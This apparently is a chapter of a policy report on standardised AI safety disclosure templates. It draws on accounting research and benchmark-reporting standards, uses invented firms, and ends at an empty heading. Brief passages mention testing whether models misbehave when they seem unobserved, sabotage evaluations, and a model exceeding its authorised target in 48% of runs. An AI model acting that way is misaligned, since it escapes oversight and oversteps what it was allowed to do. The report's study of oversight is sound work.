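The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have a similar structure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a documentation form for all providers that sign its transparency chapter and a longer safety report for providers whose models pose systemic risk. The signatories of the safety chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models.

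The documentation form covers a model's identity, size, inputs and outputs, permitted uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use. It marks who should receive each item, whether the EU's AI Office, national authorities or firms that build on the model. Tidewell would learn what inputs Orrery's model accepts and which uses Orrery permits, while only the authorities could ask for the amount of computing power used in training. One form can therefore serve several readers, but the code doesn't oblige companies to publish it, so outside researchers may have nothing to compare.

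The safety report describes the model, explains why the provider considers its risks acceptable, and documents its tests and safeguards. The code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized providers and suggests that they might be exempt from some reporting. It does not include a shorter version of the report, so the AI Office could agree to different reductions for two small providers.

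The Commission's template for public summaries of training content, which OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, is more exact about which providers may disclose less. It has sections on the provider and model, the sources of data, and how the provider processed the data. A provider that collected text from the web must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took. A small or medium-sized provider lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Both lists use the same ranking, so a reader can compare them by cutting the longer one to the length of the shorter. A firm that modified someone else's model describes only the data it added and refers readers to the original provider's summary.

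California's SB 53 lists what a large developer must disclose but doesn't provide a standard form. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that a company can meet some of these duties by publishing a system or model card. This saves work but lets each company keep its own layout.

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose a single report that would satisfy SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code. The proposal, from the research organisation Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers only models that a company's own staff use, which may be more capable than anything it has released. The company would report evidence about the means, motive and opportunity for an AI system to misbehave on its own and for an employee to misuse or steal a model.

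For a misbehaving system, evidence about means would include its scores on AI research tasks. Evidence about motive would include how it behaved in tests that seemed to offer a chance to misbehave unobserved, and evidence about opportunity would cover its permissions and how staff monitor it. The company would put the evidence about employees in a confidential annex for regulators, because that evidence could help a thief.

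A company would send a new report within 14 days if a change had undermined its argument that the model was safe to use. Otherwise it would report every three months and could refer to earlier tests that were still valid. These rules tie the length of a report to changes in risk. Delaney and colleagues also want companies to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain why they leave out any kind of evidence. They cite METR's assessment of GPT-5, in which METR said some sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model's abilities were too limited.

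The proposal would make companies harder to compare in one respect, because a model is in scope if it poses more risk than any the same company has already released. Suppose Orrery and a more cautious rival use equally dangerous models internally, but Orrery has already released one just as dangerous. The rival would have to file a full report and Orrery might not, although SB 53 would still require a brief disclosure from both. A fixed reference, such as the riskiest model anyone has released, would hold both companies to the same threshold.

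### A specimen template

The template below is an untested illustration. It has ten core fields and a module of five fields for each role. A field belongs in the core only if every firm can answer it from facts it has or can reasonably obtain, and different facts would lead to different answers. "Computing power used in training" fails because Pennant can't know it, and "Are you committed to safety?" fails because every firm would say yes.

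| | Frontier developer (F) | Application developer (A) | Deployer (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computing power and training-data summary | Instructions, filters and other changes to the model | Tasks and decisions the system affects |
| 2 | Dangerous-capability tests, with and without safeguards | Tests of the finished product for its main harms | Share of outputs that staff corrected or rejected |
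| 3 | Riskiest model in internal use, and its permissions | How quickly a person can take over | Training for staff who use the system |
| 4 | Protection of the model's weights | Retesting after the supplier changes the model | How affected people can challenge a decision |
| 5 | Information given to firms that build on the model | Information the supplier refused to give | Supplier's conditions of use, and any departures |

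Each firm with a single role answers 15 questions. One template for everyone would need 25, and Pennant would have to mark at least ten of them "not applicable". Separate templates could also have 15 questions each, but they might have no questions in common.

Here are the core fields as Tidewell and Pennant might complete them in December 2026. Pennant bought its slogan tool from Marlow, another invented firm.

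| Core field | Tidewell | Pennant | What a reader can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Role | Application developer | Deployer | Which modules to expect |
| 2. System and version | Crisis chat 4.1 | Slogan tool 3.4 | Nothing; this identifies the system |
| 3. Underlying model and supplier's report | Orrery's June model; Orrery report, 9 June | Model not known; Marlow report, 4 May | How much each firm knows about its supplier |
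| 4. Users and people affected | 3,000 people in crisis | 12 staff; shoppers who see the slogans | Who is exposed, but not the totals |
| 5. Worst realistic harm | Death of a user | Shoppers misled about a price | Severity |
| 6. Who can stop it, and how fast | Founder, within an hour | Head of marketing, same day | Both parts |
| 7. Latest safety test | Own test, March, on the previous model | No own test; Marlow report, field A2 | Date and tester, but not the score |
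| 8. Human check before output takes effect | Counsellors watch live on weekdays; nobody at weekends | Assistant skims every slogan on Fridays | Coverage and timing |
| 9. Incidents this year | 2 | 0 | Little without figures on use |
| 10. Main change since last report | Supplier's new model | None | Whether earlier answers still hold |

Fields 5 and 8 are the most useful pair. They show that Tidewell, whose service could cause a death, has no human check at weekends, while Pennant, whose service could misprint a price, has a light check on everything. Field 7 shows that Tidewell's test is older than its current model. The refusal rate from that test is in Tidewell's module, where a hospital can compare it with those of other crisis services. Pennant has no comparable figure and doesn't need one.

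EFRAG's *VSME Guidance (Annex II)* (2025) has a simple format that would help with several of these fields. For each topic, such as pollution, it offers separate yes/no boxes for whether a firm has a policy or practice, has made it public and has set targets for it. Separate boxes for whether a safeguard is planned, working or tested would stop Tidewell from presenting a plan for weekend cover as if counsellors were already on duty.

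### Citing a supplier

Pennant's short entry in field 7 needs more detail. A useful citation gives the supplier's document, its date, the field, the version tested and the finding the firm relies on. It should also state what the firm checked itself. Pennant's full entry might read: "Marlow product report, 4 May 2026, field A2, version 3.2: three misleading prices in 400 test slogans. We use version 3.4 and have not repeated the test." A reader can then see that the test covered an older version, and can find the original without searching Marlow's website.

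The copy that Pennant cites must also stay available, so the body that runs the template should keep a dated copy of every report and give each field a permanent reference.

Citations can also form chains. A hospital that uses Tidewell's service would cite Tidewell, and Tidewell would cite Orrery, so Orrery would describe its model only once. But if Orrery's report contained a mistake, every firm that cited it would repeat the mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation. So a firm should not be allowed to cite a supplier for the main harm of its own product. Tidewell would have to fill in field A2 from its own tests, because Orrery tested only the bare model.

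### When there is no answer

An empty box could mean several things, so the template should make firms say which one they mean. When asked which model a product runs on, a firm whose product contains no outside model would write "not applicable". Marlow knows the answer but may have promised its supplier to keep it secret, so it would write "not disclosed" and give the reason. Pennant would write "not known" and add that it asked Marlow on 2 November and got no reply. Questions about safeguards also need a "not done" option, which is the accurate answer about Tidewell's counsellors at weekends.

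These answers should count differently when readers compare reports. "Not applicable" is a fact about the firm and shouldn't lower anyone's opinion of it. "Not disclosed" leaves readers uncertain, but they know that an answer exists and who has it. The EU's voluntary standard handles this well by requiring a firm that withholds a trade secret to identify the disclosure it left out and reconsider the decision every time it reports. "Not known" from a deployer often reveals more about its supplier than about the deployer. If 50 of Marlow's customers gave that answer, a regulator would know to contact Marlow.

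Firms will be tempted to write "not applicable" where "not done" would be embarrassing. Where possible, a firm's earlier answers should determine which questions apply to it. As long as Pennant uses the tool only for slogans, its answer to D1 would exempt it from D4, the question about challenging a decision. If its personnel department began to sort job applications with the same tool, the answer to D1 would change and D4 would apply, so Pennant would have to explain how a rejected applicant could get a person to review the application.

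## Deciding how tightly each question should be worded

In field A3 of the specimen template, Tidewell states how quickly a person can take over from its chatbot. If the question is no more specific than that, Tidewell can answer "promptly". The designer could instead ask for the median number of minutes, over the past 30 days, between an alert and a counsellor's first typed message. Crisis services would then report the same measure, but a service whose counsellors telephone users in danger would have no typed message to time.

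Accountants would call the first wording principles-based, because it states an aim and leaves the method to judgement, and the second rules-based, because it sets out the method in detail. The choice between them became a political question in the United States after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Congress ordered staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study a move towards principles, and they reported in 2003.

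### What each kind of wording does

Supporters of rules argue that a precise test leaves little room for judgement, so two firms with the same facts should give the same answer and an outsider can check it. According to Hunter, Rose and colleagues in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, Katherine Schipper, then a member of the FASB, was among those who made this argument.

There is good evidence that people read vague words differently. *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002) reviewed experiments and surveys on this. American companies had to record certain losses, such as the cost of a lawsuit, once they were "probable". Experienced auditors attached quite different percentages to that word, and their interpretations shifted with context. A template designer should expect the same trouble with "serious incident" or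 "significant risk".

Replacing such words with percentages is of limited help, because people also struggle to estimate probabilities. Numerical rules work best for things a firm can count or calculate, such as hours of testing. They would do little to improve answers to a question about the chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon.

The case against rules is that companies arrange their business to fit them. The SEC's staff gave the example of American accounting standards for mergers, which once allowed two methods. A company had to pass 12 tests to use one of them. A company that acquired 90% of another through an exchange of shares could pass, but one that acquired 89% could not, so two deals that were almost the same in substance would look quite different in the accounts. With an exact threshold like this, which accountants call a bright line, a company also knows how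 far it must adjust a deal to get the result it wants. The staff therefore thought the comparability such rules produce was often "illusory".

The staff didn't want bare principles either. Without guidance, each firm has to decide for itself what a broad aim requires, and it will tend to decide in its own favour. They recommended "objectives-oriented" standards, which state their aim, give enough guidance for firms to apply them consistently, and avoid exceptions and percentage tests. They admitted that detailed rules might still produce more uniform accounts in some narrow areas, and warned that their own approach depended on rigorous enforcement.

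Dye and Verrecchia (1995), in *Discretion vs Uniformity*, used a mathematical model to study when managers should have more discretion over how they report expenses. Discretion eased the conflict between a manager and the firm's current shareholders. But current shareholders who want to sell may welcome flattering figures, which creates a second conflict, with new investors. When the model included both conflicts, more discretion sometimes made matters worse. It still helped if outsiders could see the manager's pay contract, or if the firm measured the rest of its earnings without error.

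There is a rough parallel in AI. Suppose Orrery's head of safety gets a bonus when releases ship on time. Customers who know about the bonus can treat a loosely worded answer with more suspicion than other customers can. Wherever a template lets the firm choose its method, it may therefore be worth asking what the people who chose it are rewarded for. The parallel is limited because the model concerns expenses, which eventually show up in cash, while a weak safety test may never be detected.

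Rules also accumulate, because each one raises questions that call for another. Nelson reported that complexity leads people to disregard important information, and that those who know the subject well cope better. Forty pages of definitions would therefore favour Orrery, whose lawyers can search them for a helpful exception, over Tidewell, whose founder would read them in spare time and might miss an exception that applies.

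### What managers did with leases

Much of the evidence comes from lease accounting. Under the old standards, a company that leased a machine for most of its useful life had to put the machine on its balance sheet, along with a matching debt. A shorter lease could stay off, which suited managers who wanted to show less debt. One American test set the threshold at 75% of the machine's expected life, while the international standard referred to "the major part" of it. Hunter and colleagues recount that when an American standard first put the longer leases on the balance sheet, companies that had relied on them switched to the kind that could stay off.

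Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, asked chief financial officers to classify a lease under a more precise or a less precise standard. Under the less precise one, the officers were less likely to choose the flattering treatment. They also agreed with one another more, although people usually expect loose wording to make answers diverge. Lim and Cheng (2016), reviewing this research in *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation*, explained that the nearly 100 executives worried about being second-guessed and about the possible costs of regulation and lawsuits.

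Real companies behaved similarly. Collins, Pasewark and Riley (2012), in *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards*, matched Fortune Global 500 firms that used American rules with firms that used IFRS, for 2007 to 2009. The firms using American rules were more likely to keep leases off the balance sheet.

Hunter and colleagues then showed how much the result depends on what managers stand to gain. They gave a version of the same case to 135 experienced preparers of accounts, 59 from the United States and 76 from Bangladesh. Some read that the company paid its executives in shares they could sell at any time, and others read that the executives had to hold their shares for at least five years. Participants rated their decision from 1 (definitely off the balance sheet) to 10 (definitely on it).

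With short-term pay, the vaguer standard again produced the more cautious answers. With long-term pay, the average under the vaguer standard fell from 6.9 to 5.1 while the average under the 75% rule did not change significantly, so the precise rule produced the more cautious answers. Hunter and colleagues suggested that preparers with long-term goals worried less about regulators and more about showing a large debt for years.

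Even the 75% rule required some judgement in this case. The lease ran for seven years, with an option to renew for an eighth that counted only if the renewal price was a bargain. If the equipment had a useful life of ten years, the classification would depend on whether the price was a bargain, since seven years is 70% of that life and eight is 80%. Nelson described a similar response among tax preparers, who reacted to a stricter standard by reading the evidence more generously.

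An earlier survey by Nelson and two colleagues shows that precise rules can both help and hinder auditors. The 253 audit managers and partners surveyed described 515 attempts by clients to manage their earnings. The table gives the share of these attempts that auditors made the client correct. A client "restructured" a transaction if it changed the deal itself, for example by rewriting a contract, instead of just choosing a convenient estimate.

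| | Client had not restructured | Client had restructured | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise standard | 115 of 292 (39%) | 7 of 21 (33%) | 122 of 313 (39%) |
| Precise standard | 97 of 156 (62%) | 7 of 46 (15%) | 104 of 202 (51%) |

A precise standard helped the auditor when the client had not prepared and helped the client when it had, because that side could point to the rule. Clients restructured in 23% of attempts under precise standards and 7% under imprecise ones.

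Overall, auditors still corrected a larger share of attempts under precise standards. That advantage would disappear if clients restructured about half the time and the correction rates stayed the same. So a tightly worded template might work well in its first year and less well once firms have learned exactly where its limits are. The survey covers only attempts that auditors noticed and were willing to describe, so it probably misses the most skilful ones.

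These studies give only qualified support for loose wording in a safety template. The financial officers were cautious because they expected somebody to challenge them. Nobody checked the first Hiroshima answers for accuracy, and a firm that expects no challenge can exploit a vague question without restructuring anything.

### Findings that pull in different directions

Outside leasing, findings are mixed on whether principles-based standards improve accounts. Folsom, Hribar and colleagues, in *Principles-Based Standards and Earnings Attributes*, scored American accounting standards by how rules-based each one was, then used annual reports to estimate how much each firm relied on each standard. Firms that relied more on principles-based standards reported earnings that better predicted their future cash flows.

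But the firms in that comparison were in different kinds of business. The standard on derivatives is among the most rules-based, and the one on inventory is among the least. A company with many derivatives may be harder to forecast than one with a lot of inventory, whatever standards it uses.

Ahmed, Neel and Wang (2013) found the opposite when they compared companies in 20 countries that made IFRS compulsory in 2005 with companies in countries that kept other standards. Lim and Cheng report that the IFRS adopters smoothed their earnings more, reported more aggressively and were slower to recognise losses. However, IFRS is a poor proxy for principles-based standards, since the SEC's staff had judged some of its standards rules-based and others too general. Enforcement may also explain part of the conflict, because Folsom and colleagues studied firms under a single regulator, while the IFRS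 adopters were overseen by many. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2021) finds, in a theoretical model, that principles give investors more relevant information but are harder to enforce.

The evidence on lawsuits is mixed too. Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler (2012) examined American class actions over alleged accounting violations from 1996 to 2005. Plaintiffs were more likely to cite the principles-based parts of the standards, perhaps because a company that breaks a complicated rule can plead an innocent mistake. But Kadous and Mercer (2011) found that when a client's reporting was aggressive, most mock juries ruled against the auditor if the reporting broke a precise standard, and for the auditor if the standard was imprecise.

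Both findings can be true, because the first is about which cases people bring and the second is about who wins them. A lawyer at Orrery could conclude that a loosely worded safety question might attract more complaints about the company's answer but also make that answer easier to defend.

### A fixed formula for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, sets tightly worded requirements for ordinary employers. Those that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants must get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and tell candidates about the tool (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). If Pennant opened shops in the city and used its tool to sort applications there, the law could apply to it.

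Every audit uses the same formula. The auditor works out what share of each racial, ethnic or sex group the tool selects, and divides it by the share for the group it selects most often. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is:

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

A ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign of discrimination, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*. Two employers who both report 0.75 have at least used the same calculation.

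The same ratio can still mean different things at different employers. Suppose a small employer's tool selected 16 of 40 men and 3 of 10 women, which also gives 0.75. If it had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 1.00. At Pennant, with thousands of applicants, a single decision would not visibly change the ratio. The city's rules also leave open how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who built software to do the calculations, report in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that data reliability was one of the problems they met.

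The bigger weakness is that employers decide for themselves, before applying the formula, whether the law covers their tools. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, so Pennant could conclude that its recruiters give more weight to interviews than to the tool's score, and publish nothing.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Those figures don't give a compliance rate, because outsiders don't know how many of the employers used a tool that the law covers. Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used one, but only 9% if 200 did. The paper calls this condition "null compliance", since an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether an employer broke the law or was exempt.

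Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools in the city may be fair, or employers with worse ratios may have decided the law did not cover them. A reader can't tell which explanation is right from the formula, because it makes only the published audits comparable.

The city's consumer department also had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers had disclosed nothing, according to the New York State comptroller's summary of an audit published in December 2025 (reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The audit covered enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to AI Audits USA, the department had found one problem in a group of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible ones in the same group.

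A safety template could avoid much of this by requiring firms to answer even when they think a question doesn't apply to them. Pennant would have to state whether any software scores or ranks its applicants and, if it claims an exemption, how recruiters use the score. All 391 employers would then have answered, some of them wrongly, and an inspector could have checked each answer against the company's records. Such a rule should specify the facts that determine coverage as tightly as it specifies the arithmetic.

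### Three safety questions, each worded two ways

The wordings and answers below are illustrations. Both versions call for a fuller answer than the "Does your organization do X?" questions in the first Hiroshima form.

| Subject | Principles-based wording | Rules-based wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability testing | How did you satisfy yourselves that the model gives no significant help with biological weapons? | Did outside biologists spend at least 100 hours seeking such help from the model, with its safeguards off, before release? |
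| Incident handling | How do you make sure that you respond to serious incidents in good time? | How many hours passed between the first report of your latest serious incident and the first step that limited the harm? |
| Stopping a release | How can a safety concern stop a release? | Who can stop a release alone, who can overrule that person, and when did anyone last use the power? |

The testing question goes to companies that train models, so the small firm here is Larkfield, the start-up with the translation model. Orrery answers the open version with thirty pages describing a dozen tests. Larkfield reasonably answers that it spent only 12 hours on biology because its model contains less knowledge of the subject than older models that anyone can download. But Orrery's thirty pages could be misleading if its staff ran twenty tests and wrote up only the twelve in which the model seemed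 least dangerous.

On the strict version, Orrery answers "yes" and Larkfield answers "no", which makes Larkfield, the firm with the weaker model, look careless. Larkfield could change its answer to "yes" by paying two biologists $200 an hour for 50 hours each, but this would cost $20,000 and produce little useful information. If Orrery used to spend 400 hours on such tests, it could save money by cutting them to 100 and still answer "yes". The number of hours also reveals little unless the biologists know the subject and use a sound test protocol.

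The strict wording works better for incidents. When asked the open question, Orrery describes a team on duty around the clock and four severity levels, while Tidewell says its founder reads every complaint personally. When asked for hours, Orrery reports 6. Tidewell reports 61, because a user complained at eight on a Friday evening and nobody read the message until nine on Monday morning. Both descriptions sound responsible, but a hospital would learn more from Tidewell's figure.

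This question has no pass mark, which makes it harder to game than the one about biologists. If it asked whether the firm had responded within 72 hours, both firms would say yes, and neither would have a reason to do better. Leases would also have been harder to hide if companies had disclosed each lease's length as a percentage of the asset's life, because readers would have noticed how many stood at 74%.

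A firm can still manipulate the number. Orrery might start the clock when its review team labels a complaint serious, hours after the user sent it, or count an automatic warning message as the first step. Either firm could also report a trivial event that it handled quickly as its "latest serious incident". The question therefore needs a definition of "serious" and a rule that the clock starts with the first message from anyone, inside or outside the firm. The open version is easier to manipulate, because a firm can describe an excellent procedure it has never used.

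When the question about releases is worded openly, the answers mostly show how many committees a firm has. Orrery writes two pages about its review boards, while Tidewell writes that six people share an office and anyone can object. A reader can't tell from either answer whether an objection would stop a release.

The strict version gets short, comparable answers. Orrery names its chief safety officer, adds that the chief executive can overrule the officer, and gives March 2026 as the last time the officer stopped a release. Tidewell names its founder, whom nobody can overrule, and writes that the founder has never stopped a release. Orrery could inflate its record by having the officer "stop" a release that engineers had already postponed for a bug. It could also give the power to someone whose bonus depends on the launch, so a follow-up question about pay would be useful.

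Also requiring that the person not run the product team would make sense at Orrery, but at Tidewell the only person who qualifies may be the part-time bookkeeper. Tidewell could satisfy the rule by naming her, although she would be very unlikely to overrule a colleague on a clinical question. It would be more honest for the founder to hold the power and for the report to show that nobody independent checks its use.

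### A fixed field with room to explain

How tightly a question should be worded depends on what it asks about. Bromwich, Benston and Wagenhofer, in *Principles-versus-rules-based accounting standards*, objected to the SEC staff's preference for one form of standard because the suitable format depends on what the standard regulates. In a safety template, fixed fields suit dates, names, versions and counts, but not the question of whether a firm did enough testing, which depends on the model and its uses.

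Many questions can combine a fixed field with a required explanation of any departure from a reference value. For dangerous-capability testing, every model developer would report the hours it spent, with 100 as the reference, and explain any lower figure. Larkfield might write: "12 hours, two biologists, finished on 3 August. The model scored below two older public models on a standard biology test, so we stopped. Scores attached." Orrery would write "400 hours", and readers would notice if the figure fell to 100 the next year.

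Larkfield no longer has a reason to waste $20,000, since it can go below the reference if it explains why. The weakness is that a firm could give the same empty explanation every year, such as that its approach was "proportionate to its risk profile". The instructions should therefore require at least one claim that someone could disprove if it were false, such as Larkfield's scores.

A designer could also limit who may use the explanation. In a model by Gao, Sapra and Xue, summarised in Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting*, principles work better when the evidence about a company's accounts is strong enough, and rules work better when it is weak, because managers can manipulate weak evidence more easily. By the same reasoning, Larkfield could depart from the 100 hours only after an outside tester had run a short standard biology test on its model.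 Without that result, the 100 hours would become a requirement.

Nelson suggested relying more on examples than on bright-line rules, and adding provisions that put substance over form. Examples would especially help small firms. Tidewell's founder, for instance, can compare a weekend complaint with a sample case more easily than with a legal definition. A substance-over-form provision might tell firms to fill in the fixed field exactly as instructed, then say so if the result would mislead. The crisis service whose counsellors telephone users would enter "no typed messages" and also report its median time to a call. The fixed field would keep its meaning, and readers would not mistake the missing figure for neglect.

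Some questions need fewer rules once the designer chooses a better aim. Nobes (2005), in *Rules-Based Standards and the Lack of Principles in Accounting*, argued that several accounting standards needed rules partly because they did not follow the most suitable principle. The question "Do you have human oversight?" has the same fault. To make it useful, a designer would have to define oversight, define a reviewer, and set the share of outputs that a person must see. But a hospital mainly wants to know how often a person catches a harmful answer before it reaches a user. The designer could get closer to that, with fewer definitions, by asking Tidewell how many harmful answers it found last quarter and how many of those a counsellor stopped in time.

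Before choosing a wording, the designer could try each version in the case-file test. A strict wording is too crude if it produces agreement but gets the same answer with and without a safeguard. After publication, the designer can also check the wording by looking at where developers depart from it. If 30 of 40 developers depart from a field for similar reasons, the designer should rewrite that field. If one developer departs from ten fields while similar firms depart from one or two, a regulator has a reason to read that developer's report first.

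## Making test results and incident counts comparable

Even when a template defines a field precisely, the number a firm enters depends on how the firm produced it. Tidewell's refusal rate comes from a test its own staff designed, and its incident count depends on what those staff notice and what they call an incident. The template therefore has to standardise some of these methods, or at least require each firm to describe them.

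### What has to match before two scores compare

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzles in which an AI model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. It tests capability, not safety, but it shows how much a score can depend on the setup. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table from the foundation that runs the test, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on 17 November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the model needed a special setup to reach that score. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

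*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers ARC Prize's tests of the previous version, explains the two setups. On the standard setup, every company's model gets the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. The amount of reasoning the testers allowed mattered mainly on the standard setup, where the score was 17.5% at the "low" setting and 62.7% at the highest. On the adapted setup, every reasoning setting gave at least 96.7%.

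The test setup can change which model ranks first. ARC Prize's table puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which has 97.72%. But Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, almost nine points more than Astra.

OpenAI and ARC Prize have disagreed about which setup is fair. An earlier OpenAI model scored only 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standardised approach keeps comparisons fair. It now publishes both scores with labels. This seems right, because a customer who will use OpenAI's interface needs a different figure from a researcher comparing models under equal conditions.

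A company testing its model for dangerous capabilities would have a reason to choose a weaker setup, which would make the model look safer. A safety template should therefore ask for both the score on a standard setup and the highest score the company obtained on any setup.

The setup is only one of several things that have to match:

| Condition | What a firm should report |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, test date and the company hosting the model |
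| Safeguards | Which filters and safety instructions were on |
| Task set | Name and version of the test, answer format, and any tasks left out |
| Tools and effort | Tools, reasoning setting, attempts per task, and work spent on improving the prompts |
| Grader | Who or what marked the answers, and how often human experts agreed |
| Sample size | Number of separate tasks, and of repeat runs |
| Baseline | Who or what the model was compared with, and on which version of the test |

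Even the first condition needs care. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that two hosts can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for example because one stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save money. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten government members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU. The date of a published figure also matters. OpenAI revised five figures for GPT-6 Astra after launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

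A company can mention safeguards and still leave readers unsure whether they were on during a test. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The announcement's sentence on these results attaches the condition only to Sol, so readers cannot tell from it whether Astra's safeguards were on.

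A small change in the answer format can hide a real difference in what two models know. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give the example of a test on solving problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer from several. When the test's designers later required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

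The number of attempts also affects the reported result. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. One company could correctly report 20% and another 67% for the same model. The second figure would be more relevant to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

Graders make mistakes at different rates, so their results for the same product can differ. Suppose a product gives 50 harmful answers in 1,000. A grading program that misses a fifth of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers will report 59 harmful answers (40 correctly and 19 wrongly). One that misses a tenth and wrongly flags 0.2% will report 47 (45 correctly and 2 wrongly). The International Network therefore advises evaluators to use the same graders and scoring rules for every model they compare, and to check automated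 graders against human judgement. It accepts that each model may need its own prompt if the aim is to find its best performance, but advises evaluators to refine the prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another.

Developers also need to define their baselines. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each task in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, was solved by at least two of the two to ten people who attempted it. A human score of 100% therefore describes what a group can do together. On an older set, two people scored 97% and 98% alone and 100% together. Reed and colleagues found that Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's chemistry and biology results only with those of earlier Gemini models. When they added scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. This comparison was also imperfect, because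 the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

### Standards for reporting a test

STREAM, a reporting standard published in August 2025, turns most of these conditions into a checklist. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* for chemical and biological benchmark tests after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria under six headings, and a report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. To get the full point for reporting the number of questions, for example, a company that used only part of a test must also give the test's original length and explain how it chose that part.

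The information has to be in the report itself. A company gets no credit for details that appear only in a benchmark's original paper, and a deployer that only cites its supplier's results would get little credit. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company can show it to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen the detail.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and another eight were partly met. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what result would prove the company's conclusion wrong. The companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other. For the virology test, for example, Google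 gave the margin of error but not the human scores, while the other two gave the human scores but not the margin of error.

These were among the most detailed reports then available, so the results probably make the industry look better than it is. The scoring also took judgement. For most tests, two analysts scored independently and then met to settle their differences, a process that would be expensive to repeat for hundreds of reports.

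Later work has tried to automate the check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public records of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the entries, at least one setting needed to rerun the test was missing, such as the maximum length of an answer. Settings were missing most often when developers reported on their own models. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers gave none of the basic settings, and the outsiders gave 17% on average.

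For 98.2% of all pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have nothing to check a score against. Reuel and colleagues could compare results from different organisations on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 52% of those the results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be chance, because the threshold doesn't account for how many questions a test has.

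The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard for independent testers, AEF-1. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, follows it and has published some of its findings separately from the developers. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on choosing automated benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Members of the International Network and outside experts had reached a preliminary consensus at a meeting in December 2025, according to NIST (2026), and the network then built its own guidance on NIST's draft.

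The Network's guidance mostly covers how to measure what models can do and leaves out tests of refusals and safeguards. Tidewell's main safety figure is a refusal rate, so the firm would find good advice there on graders and record-keeping, but none designed for its refusal test.

Better reporting also does not make two different tests equivalent. Two companies' reports could both get full marks on STREAM even if their tests shared no questions. A reader would know why the scores could not be compared, which is an improvement, but still could not rank the models.

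### Giving everyone the same test

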